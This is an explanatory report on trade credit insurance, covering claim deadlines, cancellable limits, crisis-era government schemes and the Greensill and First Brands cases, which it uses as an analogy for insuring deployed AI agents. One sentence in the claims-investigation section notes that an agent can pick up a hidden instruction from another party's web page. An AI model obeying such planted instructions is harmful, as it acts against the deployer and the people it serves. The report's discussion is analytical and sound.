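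Courts can be very strict about reporting deadlines. In *Export Credit Guarantee Corpn. of India Ltd. vs M/s Garg Sons International* (2013), the Supreme Court of India considered 17 claims by an exporter whose British buyer had defaulted. The exporter had to report any payment more than 30 days overdue by the 15th of each month. It reported all 17 on July 17, 1996. The court allowed the two claims that the exporter had reported in time and rejected the other 15, which made up more than two thirds of the amount claimed. Two of the 15 reports were two days late. The court refused to make exceptions on grounds of fairness and did not discuss whether the delays had cost the insurer anything.

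A strict deadline for reporting unpaid invoices is useful because an insurer that learns late about one seller's unpaid invoice may go on covering other sellers' deliveries to the same buyer. But a two-day delay is unlikely to do much harm of this kind, and a policyholder that can lose a whole claim over it has less cover than the insured percentage suggests.

### Limits the insurer can cancel

Even a policyholder that reports everything on time can lose its cover for future sales. Under the usual policy, called cancellable, the insurer can reduce or withdraw a credit limit whenever it likes. Atradius reserves the right to do so "at any time and for any reason". The change applies only to later deliveries. If Atradius withdraws the limit on the hotel chain on February 10, it still covers the €70,000 of chairs delivered in January, as long as the furniture maker meets the policy's other terms.

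If the 400 chairs are still in the workshop, though, the furniture maker has to either deliver them uninsured or find another buyer who wants them in the chain's colors. It may already have bought the wood and cut it to the chain's design. Some sellers therefore buy extra cover for the period before delivery. Even goods on a truck may not be covered, because QBE excludes shipments that the seller could still reasonably stop before they leave the country.

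Non-cancellable policies became more popular after the 2008 financial crisis, when insurers withdrew many limits. Treasury & Risk reports that more than a dozen insurers entered the export market with such policies, and the three big credit insurers added their own. Scott Ettien of the insurance broker Willis told the magazine that, despite the name, insurers could still cancel these limits but had to give at least 30 days' notice, and sometimes 60 or 90, compared with 24 hours for a cancellable limit. The longer notice gives the furniture maker time to finish and deliver an order.

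In return, the policyholder accepts a much higher deductible. According to Ettien, this suits large companies with their own credit departments, because the insurer trusts them to know their customers. Smaller sellers get more from a cancellable policy, since they depend on the insurer's research.

### When is cancellable cover better for the seller?

A seller may have reason to prefer a policy that the insurer can cancel. *Trade Credit Insurance: Operational Value and Contract Choice* (Yang, Bakshi and Chen, 2021) explains why with a mathematical model of one seller, one insurer and one order. In the model, insurance protects the seller from a sudden shortage of cash and provides information about the buyer in time to stop a bad sale.

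The seller buys a policy. The insurer then decides whether to spend money on monitoring the buyer, and the seller can't check whether it does. An insurer that monitors may learn that the buyer's condition has changed, and under a cancellable policy it can then withdraw cover and refund some or all of the premium. Finally, the seller either delivers on credit or sells the goods elsewhere for a lower but certain price.

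The following numbers are invented, but they fit the model. The order is worth €100,000, and monitoring costs the insurer €500.

| What the insurer learns | How likely this is | Chance of default | Average receipts if the seller delivers uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 80% | 2% | €98,000 |
| Medium risk | 15% | 20% | €80,000 |
| High risk | 5% | 60% | €40,000 |

Suppose the seller can get €85,000 elsewhere. It should then deliver only if the risk is low. But with full cover that the insurer can't cancel, the seller receives €100,000 whether or not the buyer pays, so it delivers even if the risk is high. Because monitoring would then save the insurer nothing, the insurer doesn't monitor. The average chance of default is 7.6 percent and the insurer in the model makes no profit, so the premium is €7,600 and the seller is left with €92,400.

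A deductible could discourage the risky sales, but only if it exceeded €75,000. Delivering earns the seller up to €15,000 more than selling elsewhere, and at medium risk the seller has a 20 percent chance of paying the deductible, so a smaller one wouldn't always stop it from delivering. A deductible that large leaves only €25,000 insured, and a seller that is short of cash might not survive a default. It also gives the insurer less reason to monitor. Stopping the risky sales saves the insurer an average of only €1,500 in claims, so it won't monitor if doing so costs more than that, even though the information is worth up to €3,000 to the insurer and seller together.

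Cancellation solves both problems. The insurer can offer full cover for a premium of €2,625, which it refunds if it cancels. At medium risk it expects to pay €20,000 in claims, so it prefers to cancel and refund the €2,625, and the seller takes the €85,000 instead. Across good and bad news, the seller averages €94,900, €2,500 more than under the fixed policy. Yang, Bakshi and Chen prove that whenever the seller's alternative is good enough that a medium-risk sale would be a mistake, the best cancellable policy gives the seller the full value that insurance can provide.

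The result changes in a downturn. Suppose the seller can now get only €60,000 elsewhere. A medium-risk sale is now worth making, since it brings in €80,000 on average. But the insurer still cancels cover, because it would pay for a default and gets no share of the profit. If the seller then sells elsewhere, it averages €89,900, which is €2,500 less than under the fixed policy.

The seller could instead deliver without insurance. In this example, that would be better unless a default cost the seller more than €100,000 on top of the unpaid invoice, for instance through forced sales of its assets. Real sellers may be more cautious. Yang, Bakshi and Chen cite Total Security Systems, a small British supplier that gave up a £100,000 order in 2009 after its insurer canceled cover, even though the supplier thought the buyer was unlikely to default.

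Cheap monitoring makes this problem worse. It lowers the premium, and with it the refund the insurer owes if it cancels, so canceling costs the insurer less. Yang, Bakshi and Chen find that a seller with poor alternatives therefore generally prefers non-cancellable cover when monitoring is cheap. They suggest that better information technology and the weak markets after 2008 may together explain why non-cancellable cover became more popular.

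Cancellable cover becomes more attractive when the seller can't verify what the insurer tells it. An insurer that can't cancel has an interest in exaggerating every risk to put the seller off delivering, so the seller ignores its warnings and the insurer has no reason to monitor. Cancellation is more believable than a warning because the insurer has to give up the refund. But a seller that sees only the cancellation can't tell a medium risk from a high one.

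Yang, Bakshi and Chen also examine a mixed policy in which the insurer can cancel only part of the cover. This policy gives the seller the full benefit of insurance in more situations, because the insurer gains less by canceling and the seller keeps some protection if the insurer does cancel. Some insurers already sell non-cancellable cover as a supplement to a cancellable policy.

The model fits the general pattern of the market, where most cancellable policies have no deductible and non-cancellable ones tend to have large deductibles. However, Yang, Bakshi and Chen did not test it on insurers' records. In the model, the seller's only possible mistake is to deliver to a risky buyer. Real sellers can also neglect to chase invoices or report them late, which helps explain why insurers make them bear a share of each loss even when the policy is cancellable. The model also assumes that canceling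 cover doesn't affect the buyer, but a hotel chain may fail because its suppliers all stop giving it credit. The researchers leave this possibility to later work.

They think their argument also applies to other kinds of insurance, besides trade credit, where the insurer can monitor the risk better than the policyholder can. Their example is insurance against interruptions at a customer's or supplier's premises, where the danger also lies outside the policyholder's own business.

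## How has credit insurance fared in crises and frauds?

Credit insurers protect themselves by cutting a buyer's coverage limit before the buyer fails. During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, they cut so many limits at once that critics accused them of causing failures. During the pandemic in 2020, governments stepped in before insurers could make similar cuts. Two later collapses raised other problems. When Greensill Capital failed in 2021, its creditors held policies that the insurer disputed. First Brands went bankrupt in 2025, and prosecutors allege that it had borrowed by deception.

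### Why insurers cut cover in 2008

Insurance News' *UK Government props up trade credit insurance market* reports that a 58 percent rise in fourth-quarter claims led insurers to restrict cover severely. Few premiums are high enough to cover such a rise. If claims were 58 percent above expectations, the American furniture maker's insurer would lose about $7,000 on the $47,300 premium. The insurer could raise the premium at the next renewal, but cutting a credit limit protects it from the next delivery onward.

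Insurers count on a few buyers failing while the rest pay, but in a recession many buyers can fail together. If 1,000 buyers each had an average 1 percent chance of default in a year and failed independently, an insurer would expect 10 defaults a year and would see more than 20 less than once in 600 years. If instead one year in ten were a recession that tripled every buyer's chance of default, and the average stayed at 1 percent, the chance would be about 0.8 percent in good years and 2.5 percent in recessions. The insurer would then see more than 20 defaults about once in 12 years.

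The insurer's grades for buyers might be right on average over many years, but in a recession they would all be too optimistic at once. Insuring more buyers wouldn't help, because the recession would affect all of them.

### Did the cuts prevent losses or cause them?

Suppose the hotel chain buys €6 million of supplies a year on 60-day terms, so it owes its suppliers about €1 million at any time. Its suppliers then lose their cover and demand cash on delivery. For the next 60 days, the chain has to pay for its old and new deliveries together, so it needs an extra €1 million just when banks are least willing to lend. According to the *Issues note on macroprudential aspects of trade credit insurance* (2022), companies in the euro area owe their suppliers €3.2 trillion in trade credit, which is 18 percent of their financing and second only to loans.

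If the chain finds the money, the insured debt falls to zero within 60 days, and the insurers lose nothing even if the chain later fails. The chain therefore has to raise the same €1 million that the insurers stop risking. The insurers argue that a chain in real trouble would have failed anyway, and that its suppliers would have lost more money. Their critics reply that a chain with a temporary shortage of cash would have survived if everyone had kept calm.

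Each insurer also has a reason to cut its limit before its competitors do, because one that keeps its limit may be left covering most of the remaining debt. Depositors in a bank run face much the same choice, and a run can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived.

In a British Retail Consortium survey, 38 percent of large retailers and 28 percent of small and medium-sized ones said that losing cover had hurt their business. *Evaluation of the Trade Credit Reinsurance (TCR) scheme* (Meiske, Johnson and colleagues, 2023), the official evaluation of Britain's 2020 scheme, cites this survey and repeats a newspaper's report that the withdrawal of cover triggered the collapse of many retailers, including the chain store Woolworths. Retailers had an interest in blaming the insurers, though, and insurers would have cut their limits on weak retailers first. One would therefore expect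 many of those retailers to fail whether or not losing cover was the cause.

Better evidence would compare similar buyers that did and did not lose cover. The closest research is a pair of studies whose data end in 2006, so neither can measure the effect of the 2008 cuts. *The Private Export Credit Insurance Effect on Trade* (van der Veer, 2015) used a leading insurer's records from 1992 to 2006 and consistently found that private credit insurance increased exports. If so, withdrawing it probably prevents some good sales along with the bad ones. Its companion, *Loss Shocks in Export Credit Insurance Markets* (van der Veer, 2019), examines how claims affect the price and availability of cover.

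### Britain's £5 billion top-up scheme

In April 2009 the British government offered to sell extra insurance to suppliers whose cover had shrunk, up to £5 billion in total. According to the National Audit Office's *Support to business during a recession* (2010), the state's cover lasted six months and could never exceed what the private insurer still provided, and the private insurer bore the first loss.

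If an insurer had cut a limit from £80,000 to £50,000, the supplier could buy back the £30,000. After a cut to £30,000, it could only double its cover to £60,000, and after a cut to zero, it could buy no extra cover.

The government required the private insurer to keep a stake, and so avoided becoming the sole insurer of the buyers that the industry trusted least. Lord Mandelson, the business secretary, had promised not to "prop up bad businesses". But the rule also shut out the suppliers in the worst position. Phil McCabe of the Forum of Private Business complained about this in Insurance Times' *Government credit insurance top up scheme is a flop*, and a spokesman for another small business group said the credit insurers had let themselves down. Of the 109 state policies sold, 20 ended early because the private insurer had withdrawn the rest of its own cover.

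The scheme also started late. At first it was open only to suppliers that lost cover from April 1, 2009. Many of the cuts had come earlier, which *Boost for business as credit insurance top-up extended* (Thompson, 2009) gives as one reason for the very low demand. In June the government opened the scheme to suppliers that had lost cover since October 2008. Another complaint was the price, which at 2 percent was three times that of a similar French scheme, according to Insurance Times' *The Budget's help to secure traders' cover costs three times as much*.

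By August the scheme had provided £7 million of cover to 52 companies. The government then halved the price and doubled the maximum to £2 million for each supplier and buyer. When the scheme closed in December, it had sold £18.6 million of cover, less than 0.4 percent of the £5 billion available. Officials had said earlier, in Insurance Times' *Limits changed and prices halved after low take up of cover*, that they never assumed demand would reach the full amount.

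Demand stayed tiny even after the government had dealt with the dates and the price, so the bigger obstacle was probably the exclusion of suppliers with no cover left. By the autumn, many suppliers may also have found other customers or got used to selling uninsured.

The state had paid one claim by then, for £81,000, or 0.4 percent of the cover it sold. Only 20 policies had run their full term when the NAO counted, and the scheme never covered the buyers that insurers had dropped completely, so the low claims are weak evidence that insurers had cut limits on buyers that mostly went on paying. Atradius, one of the four large insurers taking part, said in Strategic Risk's *Credit insurance top up scheme now open to more companies* that it was supporting trade by "covering risks prudently and responsibly", but the top-up figures are too small to show whether it was right.

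### Why governments acted first in 2020

Insurers' grades of companies depended heavily on their accounts and on how they had paid in normal times, so the grades were suddenly of little use when Covid-19 arrived. A hotel chain with excellent accounts for 2019 might have had no guests in April 2020. Analysts at Morgan Stanley thought credit insurers' losses from the pandemic could reach $46 billion, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *Trade credit insurance guarantee*.

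British insurers had already begun to cut limits by March, when they and their policyholders warned the government. Meiske and colleagues cite an estimate from the European Commission's file on the scheme that insurers would withdraw 30 to 55 percent of British cover without help. The insurers later gave the evaluators a lower range, 7 to 35 percent, and said they might have raised premiums by 5 to 25 percent. The first estimate may be too high, since it comes from the process of getting the scheme approved.

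In 2009 the government considered reinsuring the credit insurers but rejected the idea. This time it chose to reinsure them, so suppliers didn't have to apply for anything. Only 39 percent of the policyholders in the evaluators' survey knew the scheme existed. The insurers' trade association put the industry's exposure to British buyers at about £100 billion (ABI 2020).

Sharma (2020), then business secretary, told Parliament that the state would pay 90 percent of claims up to a total of £3 billion, and all claims between £3 billion and £10 billion. Insurers would have paid £300 million whether claims reached £3 billion or £10 billion, so they had no money of their own at stake between those totals. When the government extended the scheme into 2021, it made insurers bear 10 percent of all claims up to £10 billion.

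In exchange, the government was to take £90 of every £100 in premiums and hand back £31.50 for running costs. Because of European state aid rules, the government instead took all the premiums for 2020 and refunded each insurer's costs, but the original split applied from January 2021. The insurers had to promise not to reduce credit limits because of Covid-19, and to pay no dividends or senior bonuses out of the guaranteed business. Nine insurers with 85 percent of the market signed up, but only in September, having kept their cover in place since the spring in reliance on an informal agreement.

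The scheme closed in June 2021, having provided about £210 billion of cover to more than half a million businesses, according to the government's *Update on the Trade Credit Reinsurance scheme*. Claims were much lower than feared. By March 2022 the state had paid £44 million on 7,639 claims, or about two pence for every £100 covered. After administrative costs of £5.2 million, the scheme had a surplus of £212.6 million. Those figures were not final, but Meiske and colleagues expected the scheme to end in profit. Some insurers wished they had negotiated a share of the profit.

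The government was also paying furloughed workers' wages, deferring taxes and guaranteeing loans, and the evaluators attribute the low claims mainly to this support. The low claims therefore don't show that the insurers had no reason for alarm. An insurer that had downgraded every hotel in April 2020 would have been sensible on the evidence it had, even though it would have been wrong about most of them.

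The evaluators estimate that the scheme preserved £2.5 billion of economic activity, which is small beside the £575 billion of sales it covered. They modeled hypothetical scenarios, relying partly on what insurers and policyholders said they would have done, and both groups had benefited from the scheme. Still, the stability of credit limits is documented, and the state made money.

At least 11 European countries ran such schemes, and Germany and France announced theirs before Britain did. In 2021 InsuranceERM's *Covid-19 trade credit reinsurance schemes remain a mystery* reported that the British, French and German governments had refused to disclose their total premiums and claims, citing commercial sensitivity. Without Germany's totals, nobody can say whether Britain's surplus was typical. Other countries' results would have depended on how much of the premium the state took and how generously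 it supported companies in other ways.

### Greensill: when the policy is in dispute

Greensill Capital was a finance company that paid businesses' suppliers early, at a discount, and collected the full amount from the businesses later. It raised much of the money from investors, including funds run by Credit Suisse. Credit insurance helped to reassure these investors, because the insurer was supposed to pay if a business didn't.

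Some of the policies came from BCC Trade Credit, an Australian underwriting agency that issued policies on behalf of Insurance Australia Group (IAG). IAG owned half of BCC until it sold its stake to Tokio Marine in April 2019, according to Insurance News' *IAG settles in $4 billion Greensill lawsuit*.

The insurer then declined to renew the cover. Greensill tried and failed to get it restored, and filed for insolvency in March 2021. TheLawyerMag's *Insurer IAG settles one front of the Greensill legal war* calls the refusal the first domino. But Reinsurance News adds that Greensill couldn't repay a $140 million loan from Credit Suisse and that its largest client, the metals group GFG Alliance, was defaulting on its debts. Greensill depended so heavily on GFG that it might have failed even with its insurance intact.

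The insurer's decision threatened Greensill, the policyholder, because its whole business was advancing other people's money and it had trouble raising more without insurance. The decision also threatened any client that needed new advances to repay old ones. By contrast, a furniture maker that loses cover on one hotel chain can sell its chairs to other buyers.

The insurers refused to pay Greensill's creditors under the policies. Eleven sets of court proceedings followed, seeking more than A$7 billion (about US$4.9 billion), which is more than ICISA's members together paid in claims worldwide in 2025. In May 2026, IAG (2026) referred to policies "purportedly issued" by BCC on IAG's behalf, which suggests that IAG disputed whether the policies bound it.

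| Claimant | Amount claimed, before interest | Settlement announced |
|---|---|---|
| Greensill Bank | A$4 billion | May 29, 2026 |
| Credit Suisse | A$2.8 billion | September 25, 2026 |
| White Oak, an American lender | A$170 million | October 28, 2026 |

The Credit Suisse settlement came just before a five-month trial was due to start in Sydney (Atkins, 2026, *Insurers avert Credit Suisse's giant Greensill claim*). The White Oak deal closed the last of the Greensill proceedings, according to *IAG settles final Greensill proceeding* (Wood, 2026). All three settlements are confidential. IAG said the Credit Suisse deal would have no material effect on its results (Claims Journal, 2026, *Insurance Australia Group Settles $2B Credit Suisse Lawsuit Over Greensill Collapse*). Most of the money in that deal reportedly came from the insurance broker Marsh, not from the insurers named on the policies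 (Sellers, 2026, *Marsh picks up the biggest share of Greensill bill as Credit Suisse*).

The parties settled these cases, so there was no judgment on whether the insurers owed the money. The creditors had waited more than five years, compared with about six months for the furniture maker on an undisputed claim. Anyone who lends against an insurance policy relies on the insurer being willing as well as able to pay, and a strong credit rating is evidence only that it is able. The same would be true of a business that adopted an AI system because somebody had insured it.

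### First Brands: when the invoices may be false

First Brands, a car parts maker based in Cleveland, filed for bankruptcy on September 28, 2025. It reported liabilities of $10 billion to $50 billion and assets of $1 billion to $10 billion, according to the newsletter writer Bawa (2026) in *First Brands $2.3B Fraud (2025)*. Funds run by UBS, which had inherited Credit Suisse's Greensill claim, had about $500 million at stake.

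About four months later, federal prosecutors in New York charged the company's founder, Patrick James. *Who Really Killed First Brands?* (Parlato, 2026) reports their allegation that James obtained billions of dollars in loans through deception between 2018 and 2025. According to Bawa, the company allegedly fabricated $2.3 billion of receivables, which are unpaid invoices that a company can sell or borrow against.

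Most of a credit insurer's work does not detect invented invoices. Suppose a dishonest furniture maker makes up a €100,000 invoice to the hotel chain and sells it to a bank for €98,000. The bank's insurer examines the chain's accounts, finds them sound and grants a limit. The insurer's grade for the chain may be accurate, but the chain never ordered the furniture, so it owes nothing.

After 60 days the furniture maker pays the bank €100,000, pretending that the money came from the chain. It raises that sum by selling another false invoice, for about €102,000. After eight years of this, the false debt reaches roughly €264,000. Meanwhile, the bank and the insurer see a customer that pays every invoice on time, which would make the insurer more confident.

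When the new money stops, the whole debt goes unpaid. The insurer may then refuse the claim because its policy covers only what a buyer owes for delivered goods, and the seller delivered none. In that case the bank bears the loss, even though it paid for insurance.

In its evaluation of the 2020 scheme, Meiske's team says fraud was not a notable concern, because it is uncommon in this market and would require policyholders and their trading partners to fabricate a transaction together. Insurers also had their own fraud checks. But the furniture maker in this example could fabricate a sale without the hotel chain's help, as long as nobody asks the chain whether it owes the money. The obvious remedy is to ask buyers to confirm their debts, at least for the largest invoices and a random sample of the rest. That costs money and may annoy good customers, and a seller can still supply a false contact.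 An insurer of AI systems that relied on a deployer's own test results would need a similar outside check.

Recovering money is also harder after this kind of fraud. An insurer that pays an ordinary claim can pursue the buyer for the debt, but an invented invoice has no debtor, so the victims have to sue whoever they think was responsible. First Brands proposed to repay its creditors largely through lawsuits against insiders, but a bankruptcy judge rejected the plan in August 2026 (Knauth, 2026, *Judge Rejects First Brands' Plan to Pay Down Debts by Pursuing Lawsuits*).

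## What takes the buyer's place when AI is insured?

In trade credit insurance, the hotel chain owes the money and causes the loss by not paying. Its suppliers all report on it to the insurer, which can combine what they know. When the travel company insures its booking agent, no single party fills all these roles. The agent makes the mistake, the travel company usually has to pay for it, and the insurer's many policyholders share a model provider.

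Any of them could take the buyer's place in the comparison:

| | Buyer (trade credit) | Model provider | Deployed system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who buys the insurance | The seller | The deployer | The deployer, or the developer that built the system | The deployer itself, or a business that relies on it |
| What counts as failure | An unpaid invoice | An outage or a defective model | A wrong answer or a harmful action | Careless use or supervision of AI |
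| Who is harmed | The seller | The deployer and its customers | The deployer, its customers or strangers | The deployer's customers, partners or strangers |
| Who knows most | The buyer, and often the insurer | The provider | The provider about the model, the deployer about its use | The deployer |

### The model provider

The provider looks most like a buyer. It is a separate company that the travel company depends on but cannot inspect, and many other policyholders also deal with it. An outage resembles a missed payment because everyone can see it and agree on when it began. Trout and colleagues rank cover for such interruptions just behind cover for a business's own AI losses and its legal liabilities. This cover is similar to Yang, Bakshi and Chen's example of insurance against an interruption at a supplier's premises.

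But many AI losses don't begin with an outage. If the model runs normally but gives a customer false information, the provider may not have broken its contract. Unlike the hotel chain, which agreed to pay the €100,000 it owes, the provider never agreed that its model would always be right.

Even when the provider is at fault, it usually has to pay no more than twelve months' fees, and a new customer can recover even less. A travel company that pays $50,000 a year in monthly instalments has paid only about $8,300 after two months, so if its agent fails then, it can recover no more than that. The cap depends on the fees rather than the harm, and a false sentence that costs almost nothing to generate could lose a hotel a season's bookings.

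Intellectual property claims are the usual exception. If a photographer sues the travel company because the agent reproduced her picture, the provider may have to pay. Providers probably make this exception because they chose the training data and their customers cannot check it. Without the exception, cautious businesses might not use the models.

Providers have a reason to leave the other losses with deployers. Zhu (2026) points out in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that the same model can pose a modest risk as a supervised drafting tool and a much larger one inside a payment system. The deployer decides what the system is for and who checks its work. A provider that accepted full liability would have to inspect every customer or charge the cautious ones for the risks others take. It would also have trouble insuring itself. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of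 cover. CSIS adds that deployers in turn pass some of the risk on to consumers.

The cap also reduces what the deployer's insurer can recover. A credit insurer can pursue the hotel chain for the whole debt, but an insurer that pays the travel company would normally take over only the travel company's rights against the provider. With a $2 million judgment and a cap equal to $50,000 in yearly fees, the insurer would not recover at least 97.5 percent of what it paid, compared with 80 percent in the furniture maker's premium calculation.

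### The deployed system

The deployed system is the model plus everything the deployer adds to it, such as instructions, data, software tools and human checks. An insurer can test this system much as a credit insurer grades a buyer. Some insurers already sell guarantees of a system's performance.

Zhu distinguishes information risk, which comes from what a system tells people, from action risk, which comes from what it does. The scale runs from assistants that only produce text to tools that prepare actions for a person to approve, then agents that carry out transactions themselves, then teams of agents, and finally systems that control machines. If the travel company lets its agent issue refunds instead of recommending them, the agent moves up this scale even though the model hasn't changed. Zhu therefore wants insurers to ask what authority the deployer has given the system, who must approve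 its actions and what it is allowed to alter.

The main difficulty is that the AI system owns nothing and cannot owe money, so someone else has to pay for its mistakes. The policyholder also partly creates the system. The travel company can turn a good model into a bad system by giving it poor instructions, whereas the furniture maker has little influence over whether the hotel chain stays solvent. One grade for the hotel chain works for all its suppliers, but two travel companies using the same model may need different grades if they give it different instructions and different authority to issue refunds.

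### The deployer

When a deployer insures itself against its own mistakes, the policyholder and the counterparty are the same company, as if the hotel chain had bought insurance against its own failure to pay. The insurer then loses the credit insurer's main advantage, because the policyholder knows more about the risk than the insurer does. Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine explains the problem in Jia, Eling and Wang's *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (2025), a report for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body. Asaka writes that insurers can often judge cyber risks from public data, but that information about a company's AI mostly stays inside the company.

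The resemblance to trade credit returns if someone other than the company using the AI buys the policy. Suppose the travel company handles bookings for twenty independent hostels. The hostels cannot see how it supervises its agent, and they lose money if the agent double-books their rooms. An insurer covering all twenty could combine their reports on the travel company, as a credit insurer does with reports on a hotel chain. However, the AI policies that Jia and colleagues describe are mainly for companies that build or use AI, not for businesses that depend on someone else's use of it.

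The provider may also want insurance, in which case its customers take the buyer's place as the unseen counterparties. It sells to thousands of deployers and may be sued over what they do with its model. But their requests pass through its computers, so it can see more of their behavior than a furniture maker can see of a hotel chain's.

The deployed system is probably the best of the three to grade, because the failures happen there. An insurer would also have to judge the deployer, much as credit insurers already examine the furniture maker's credit procedures as well as its customers' accounts.

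### Own losses and liability to others

Trade credit insurance covers the policyholder's own loss from an unpaid invoice, so the policyholder can claim without anyone suing it. AI insurance can cover the policyholder's own losses, its liability to others, or both. The comparison with trade credit works much better for the policyholder's own losses.

Suppose the agent deletes the travel company's booking records, and the company spends €40,000 restoring them. It can prove the cost with the bills for that work, much as the furniture maker proves a debt with an invoice and a delivery note. The loss may be larger than expected, but it falls on the business that chose to use the agent and bought the policy.

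Suppose the agent tells customers for three weeks that a hotel has bedbugs. The claim is false, and the hotel has never dealt with the travel company or the model provider. It loses €300,000 in bookings, discovers the reason and sues. Trout and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google over false statements by its AI search feature. Wolf River lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Google was both the provider and the deployer, and the alleged victim was a third party.

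The two losses may also belong under different policies. Jia and colleagues reproduce a 2023 comparison by the insurance broker Aon, in which media liability insurance is the main cover for defamation, professional liability insurance for faulty services, and cyber insurance for privacy breaches and interrupted business. A cyber policy would normally exclude the hotel's defamation claim. If it pays only after a security breach, it might not cover the deleted records either, since agents can cause large losses without anyone breaking into a network, as Zhu notes. The travel company might therefore need several policies and still have gaps between them, whereas the furniture maker needs only one for its unpaid invoices.

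### Proof, cause and size

A missed payment is easy to establish. The due date passes and the money isn't in the seller's account.

The hotel has much more to prove. According to the Geneva Association, a victim seeking to hold a provider liable typically has to show that it suffered actual harm, that the provider broke a contract or negligently broke a duty of care, and that this caused the harm. To claim against the travel company, the hotel would similarly have to show that its bookings fell because of the agent rather than a wet summer, and that a careful company would have prevented the false statements.

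The insurer may also need to know whether the model or the travel company's own engineering was to blame, for example because its policy excludes failures that originate with the provider. Trout and colleagues describe how an investigator could find out by rerunning the customers' questions on the bare model, without the travel company's additions. If the answers no longer mention bedbugs, the cause is probably in those additions, so the investigator checks the data used to adapt the model, the documents the agent looked up, and its standing instructions. All this requires detailed logs, and few claims are large enough to justify the expense. Some of the evidence may also be outside the company's systems, because an agent can pick up a hidden instruction from somebody else's web page, which may have changed by the time anyone looks.

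Credit insurers avoid most such arguments by not paying for a disputed debt until the seller has won the dispute. A liability insurer cannot do this, because policyholders buy liability insurance to cover disputes. It often pays the policyholder's legal costs too, so it can lose money even when the policyholder wins. If the travel company spends €80,000 defending itself and wins, the hotel gets nothing and the insurer may still have to pay the €80,000.

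The travel company's possible loss from its agent also has no natural upper limit. The furniture maker, by contrast, can lose no more than the invoice amount plus the cost of trying to collect it.

### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026, and counts software as a product. According to Pliauskaite (2024) in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. According to the legal information service DataGuidance, the directive's introduction says that the law should treat an AI developer as a manufacturer.

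Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. Courts must presume a defect if the defendant withholds relevant evidence or the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. They must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if this is likely but excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons. Defendants can rebut these presumptions.

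The directive protects only individuals, and only against death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely for business use, and the loss of private data. A customer could use it if a defective travel app wiped her family photos. The hotel, as a company, could not use it, and neither could a passenger who lost money because of a wrong answer about refunds. Both would have to rely on other national laws.

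A company that puts its own name on a product can count as its manufacturer, so a travel company that brands an AI app as its own may be liable for it. If the defect lies in the model, the provider can be liable too, and the owner of the photos can claim the full amount from either company. A contract cannot limit what they owe her, so the twelve-month cap does not protect the provider from her claim.

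The cap might still protect the provider against the travel company. If the travel company compensates the customer, national law determines how much it can recover from the provider. The directive blocks recovery where the software supplier is a small business and the other company has agreed to waive its rights. It has no rule on whether a large provider's cap would hold. The provider can also avoid liability by showing that the travel company's design or instructions caused the defect. So the directive may move some losses back to providers, but deployers and their insurers cannot yet rely on this.

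Victims have three years to sue once they know about the damage, the defect and who is responsible, normally within an overall limit of ten years. An insurer may therefore receive claims long after setting the premium, possibly much later than in trade credit.

According to the Geneva Association, US courts are still working out what standard of care applies to software. Negligence cases depend heavily on the facts. As Trout and colleagues explain, courts weigh the cost of a further precaution against the harm it would have prevented. Suppose a filter for false statements about businesses costs $10,000 a year and would remove a 5 percent yearly chance of a $300,000 loss. The filter would prevent an expected loss of $15,000 a year, so leaving it out looks negligent. If the chance were only 2 percent, the expected loss would be $6,000 and leaving the filter out would look reasonable.

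Neither the travel company nor its insurer is likely to know whether the chance is 2 or 5 percent. A safety certificate would almost never settle the question, though the records behind it could help the defense. Trout and colleagues also warn that one ruling can suddenly raise the standard of care for a whole class of policyholders. Trade credit has no close equivalent, since ordering one hotel chain to pay an invoice doesn't make other chains more likely to default.

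### Berliner's nine criteria

Since the 1980s, insurers have judged new risks by nine criteria from Berliner's 1982 book on the limits of insurability. Jia and colleagues apply these criteria to generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code or other content). They conclude that the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry stand out as problems. They did not assess trade credit, so the trade credit entries below rest on the insurers' contracts and results.

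| Criterion | Trade credit | Generative AI, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Losses occur at random | Mostly, but recessions make many buyers fail together | Hard to judge where nobody has systematically tested the system |
| Maximum possible loss is manageable | Yes for one buyer, because of the credit limit | **Stands out as a problem:** faulty code or a lasting error could do damage on a huge scale |
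| Average loss is moderate | Usually, and the invoice sets an upper limit | **Stands out as a problem:** false information and regulatory fines can be very costly |
| Losses are frequent enough to measure | Yes, insurers have long records of defaults | Too few data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry is small | Often small for buyers, larger for the seller's own procedures | **Stands out as a problem:** insurers struggle to check the risk and how businesses manage it |
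| Premiums are adequate and affordable | Yes in ordinary years, at about 0.25 percent of sales | Uncertainty raises the price, perhaps too far for small businesses |
| Coverage limits are acceptable | Usually, but insurers cut them in crises | Insurers may offer only low limits |
| Cover is consistent with public policy | Yes, and governments have supported it in crises | Cover for harmful or biased content may conflict with social norms |
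| Cover is legally permissible | Yes, under well-established contracts | Changing copyright, liability and AI laws make the risk hard to define |

The CSIS report cites the same assessment but lists loss frequency, rather than average loss, as a failure. This doesn't fit well with Jia and colleagues' expectation that losses will become frequent enough to measure.

Jia and colleagues call their own verdicts subjective. The weakest is that average losses are too high, since they also say that there are too few past cases to estimate the average. They also treat generative AI as one category, although a drafting assistant and a medical adviser pose very different risks. They consider traditional AI, which makes predictions or sorts cases within a narrow task, relatively insurable.

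The verdict on the maximum loss has a stronger basis, but an insurer can protect itself by capping what the policy pays, as credit insurers do. The deployer's position is harder. The furniture maker can keep its sales to the hotel chain within the credit limit, but the travel company can cap only the refunds its agent issues, not the harm the agent's statements may cause. If it has €1 million of cover and a court orders it to pay €5 million, it must pay the other €4 million itself.

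Part of the evidence on information asymmetry comes from a survey of 600 people involved in buying business insurance in six countries. More than 90 percent wanted cover for generative AI. Demand was higher among businesses that used it often or had suffered severe failures, which Jia and colleagues take as a hint of adverse selection. But heavy users have more to lose and would want more insurance even if the insurer knew everything about them. An insurer can also ask a business how much it uses AI and what has gone wrong before. It is much harder to find out how often a system will fail next year, and the deployer may not know either. If the deployer doesn't know, somebody has to test the system.

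## How well can AI failures and exposure be measured?

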